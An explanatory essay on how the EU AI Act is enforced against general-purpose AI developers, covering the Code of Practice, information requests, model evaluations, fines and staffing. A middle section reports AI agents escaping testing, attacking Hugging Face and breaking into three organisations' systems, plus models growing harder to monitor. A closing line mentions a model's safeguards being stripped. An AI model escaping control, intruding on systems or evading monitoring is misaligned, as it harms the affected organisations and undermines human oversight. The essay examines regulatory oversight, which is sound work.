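The duty to "mitigate systemic risks" is too vague for an engineer to follow, so independent experts wrote a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of systemic-risk models, who promise to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model before its release, and in many cases let outside experts test the model.

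The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that signs can use its compliance to show that it meets the Act's requirements. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but, under Article 55, must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Companies therefore have a practical reason to sign, since a regulator can check a known list of commitments faster than an unfamiliar method. However, only compliance with formal European standards, not with the Code, creates a legal presumption that a company has obeyed the Act.

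*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. In 2025 Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

### From a request to a fine

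If the AI Office doubts, for example, a developer's claim that its model almost never helps anyone attack a power grid, the Act gives the Commission five increasingly severe options.

| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request information | Article 91 | Demand the developer's documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance | At any time, with a stated purpose and deadline |
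| Evaluate the model | Article 92 | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Demand measures | Article 93 | Require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk | To reduce a systemic risk, only after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| Remove the model | Article 93 | Require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it | Where necessary and appropriate |
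| Fine the developer | Article 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After an intentional or negligent breach |

The AI Office would first ask for the developer's test results. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a formal request and at later stages. If the developer offers during these talks to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and end the matter.

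If the test results didn't settle the question, the office could evaluate the model. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and every kind of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do, because a developer that could read the testers' questions might train the model to answer them safely.

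These powers address much of the objection that outsiders cannot see inside a frontier model. The regulation doesn't list training data among the things that can be accessed, but Article 91's phrase "any additional information" seems broad enough to include the dataset or the training records. The regulation also protects trade secrets. Experts must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission must consider their links with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

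If the Commission has preliminary evidence of a breach and sees an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that might lead to a fine. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give the company access to the evidence.

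Withdrawing the model would have the same drawback as the American order against Fable 5, because defenders would lose it along with attackers. A demand for specific safeguards, or a binding promise of tiered access, would harm defenders less. The Act allows both but doesn't require the Commission to consider the harm to defenders.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its new powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU and 29 August was a Saturday. The later date may come from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, who wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend (Boursorama,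 *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026).

One set of requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed training data summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48.

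The second set shows how easily a regulator can detect a missing document and how many companies had not produced one a year after the duty began. Some may have had a lawful excuse, since companies have until 2027 to produce the document for older models.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Another part of the Act, which covers certain AI systems, doesn't require companies to answer a simple request. Article 91 has no such exception for models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to answer. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes Virkkunen as saying that all the companies had replied by November.

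Meanwhile the Commission was dealing with AI systems that had escaped from testing over the summer. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

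*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. On 6 November it sent them further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

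As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced any formal evaluation of a model, any order to change or withdraw one, or any fine under these powers.

### Incidents during testing

An exemption for research could block the investigation. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue this puts testing outside the Commission's authority.

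Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Article 55 gives her some support, because it expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to hold a developer responsible, once it puts a model on the market, for how it built and tested that model. Under that reading, however, a developer could test a dangerous model for months without any duty under the Act, and would never have one if it decided not to release the model.

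Boursorama reports that two OpenAI models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. If either was already on sale in Europe at the time, OpenAI could find it harder to use the exemption for that model. No court has ruled on the question.

Even if the duty to report applies, which escapes count as serious incidents is unclear. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that leaves its test environment, reads some files and stops might cause none of these, although a regulator would want to hear about it. The Code's deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches covers more cases, but it applies only to companies that signed the Code.

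OpenAI and Anthropic filed reports, but Virkkunen said the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A clearer definition would not fix that problem in Europe or California.

### What a 3% fine is worth

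The Act's penalties are far larger than those of the American states. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 600 violations to match that fine.

The 3% is a ceiling, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the fixed sum of €15 million is the higher limit. A start-up with turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover. The Commission has shown it is willing to impose large penalties on American technology companies. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in July the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

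A high maximum fine helps most when a regulator has a modest chance of finding the breach. Suppose the $20 billion company could save $10 million by skipping safety tests. If every discovered breach led to the maximum fine, skipping the tests would lose the company money on average whenever the chance of discovery was above one in 60. With a $1 million fine for a single violation, the company would save money by skipping the tests even if discovery were certain.

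Even a $600 million fine does little to deter a breach that is almost impossible to detect. If the company secretly trained on a forbidden virology archive and had a one-in-1,000 chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $600,000, less than a $1 million state fine it was sure to pay. Doubling the maximum to 6% would raise the expected fine to only $1.2 million. If inspectors raised the chance of discovery to one in 20, the expected fine would be $30 million at the current maximum. The Commission also has only five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, though any step in its investigation interrupts that period (the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026)).

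### Ordering a company to delete its model

A company that pays a fine keeps the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes gone further and made companies destroy models built on data they should not have had.

In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. It alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used faces from customers' pictures to develop its software. Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had left, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos and videos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

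An order to delete a model can deter a company that would treat a fine as a cost of business. If a developer spent $300 million on a model and expected to earn billions from it, a $1 million fine would hardly matter, but losing the model would. Deleting a whole model is also easy, whereas nobody can reliably remove the influence of particular documents from a finished model's weights.

But deleting a model doesn't remove copies that have already left the company. If Everalbum had published its weights, other people could have kept using them. An order against one developer also wouldn't cover a rival's model distilled from the deleted one. The developer can train again on lawful data, and if the forbidden material was a tiny part of the original data, the new model may be just as capable. That is a satisfactory result for a privacy violation, because the company no longer profits from the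 stolen photos, but deletion may achieve nothing if the aim is to remove a dangerous ability.

Compliance with the order is also hard to verify. An official can confirm that a product has disappeared from the market but can't rule out that an engineer kept a copy. The FTC relies largely on the company's sworn statement and the threat of penalties for breaking the order.

These cases also depended on a violation of someone's rights. A developer that legally bought an archive of virus research would not have committed a comparable violation. If the developer had publicly promised to exclude such research, the FTC might have a case, since breaking that promise could be a deceptive practice. The FTC would still need evidence of what the developer trained on. It appears never to have ordered a frontier developer to delete a general-purpose model.

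The AI Act doesn't mention deletion. A developer that withdrew a model from Europe could keep the weights and sell access elsewhere. To reduce a systemic risk, the Commission might try to require a developer to retrain a model without certain data, but it would first need an evaluation that raised serious concern about the model.

### Staff and expertise

The AI Office had more than 140 employees before its powers took effect, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament who doubted that the EU had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models. She said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

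Forty people can read many replies to letters, but it is much harder for them to test several frontier models as thoroughly as the developers do, and each developer releases new models every few months. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, makes the related criticism that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories, including The Future Society, other groups and researchers such as Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computation a developer used and how its model scored in tests.

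The Commission has partly answered this. In June 2026 it appointed the Scientific Panel, whose 60 members have experience in fields such as frontier AI and technical auditing (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Commission's *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

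The whistleblower channel may prove the most useful of these for finding hidden training data, because an engineer who loaded a forbidden archive knows it was used, which a tester would struggle to detect. The panel's members are part-time advisers, mostly academics, so they can't replace permanent inspectors. It is uncertain whether the Commission can evaluate a frontier model well, because it has not yet tried.

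### The burden on smaller firms

Companies complain about the work of complying with the Act. The European Commission acknowledges that consultations in 2025 revealed problems in carrying it out, and responded with legislative amendments and a help desk. The training data template is also lighter for small and medium-sized firms, which list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

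According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model does not automatically take on all of the developer's duties. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines suggest that the company takes on a developer's duties for its changes when it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own records will almost never use close to that much.

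Most people who strip out a model's safeguards, as the Dolphin programmers did with Qwen 2, will also fall below the threshold. A lower threshold would cover them, but it would also require documentation from thousands of harmless projects, and a criminal who altered a model in private would ignore the requirement.
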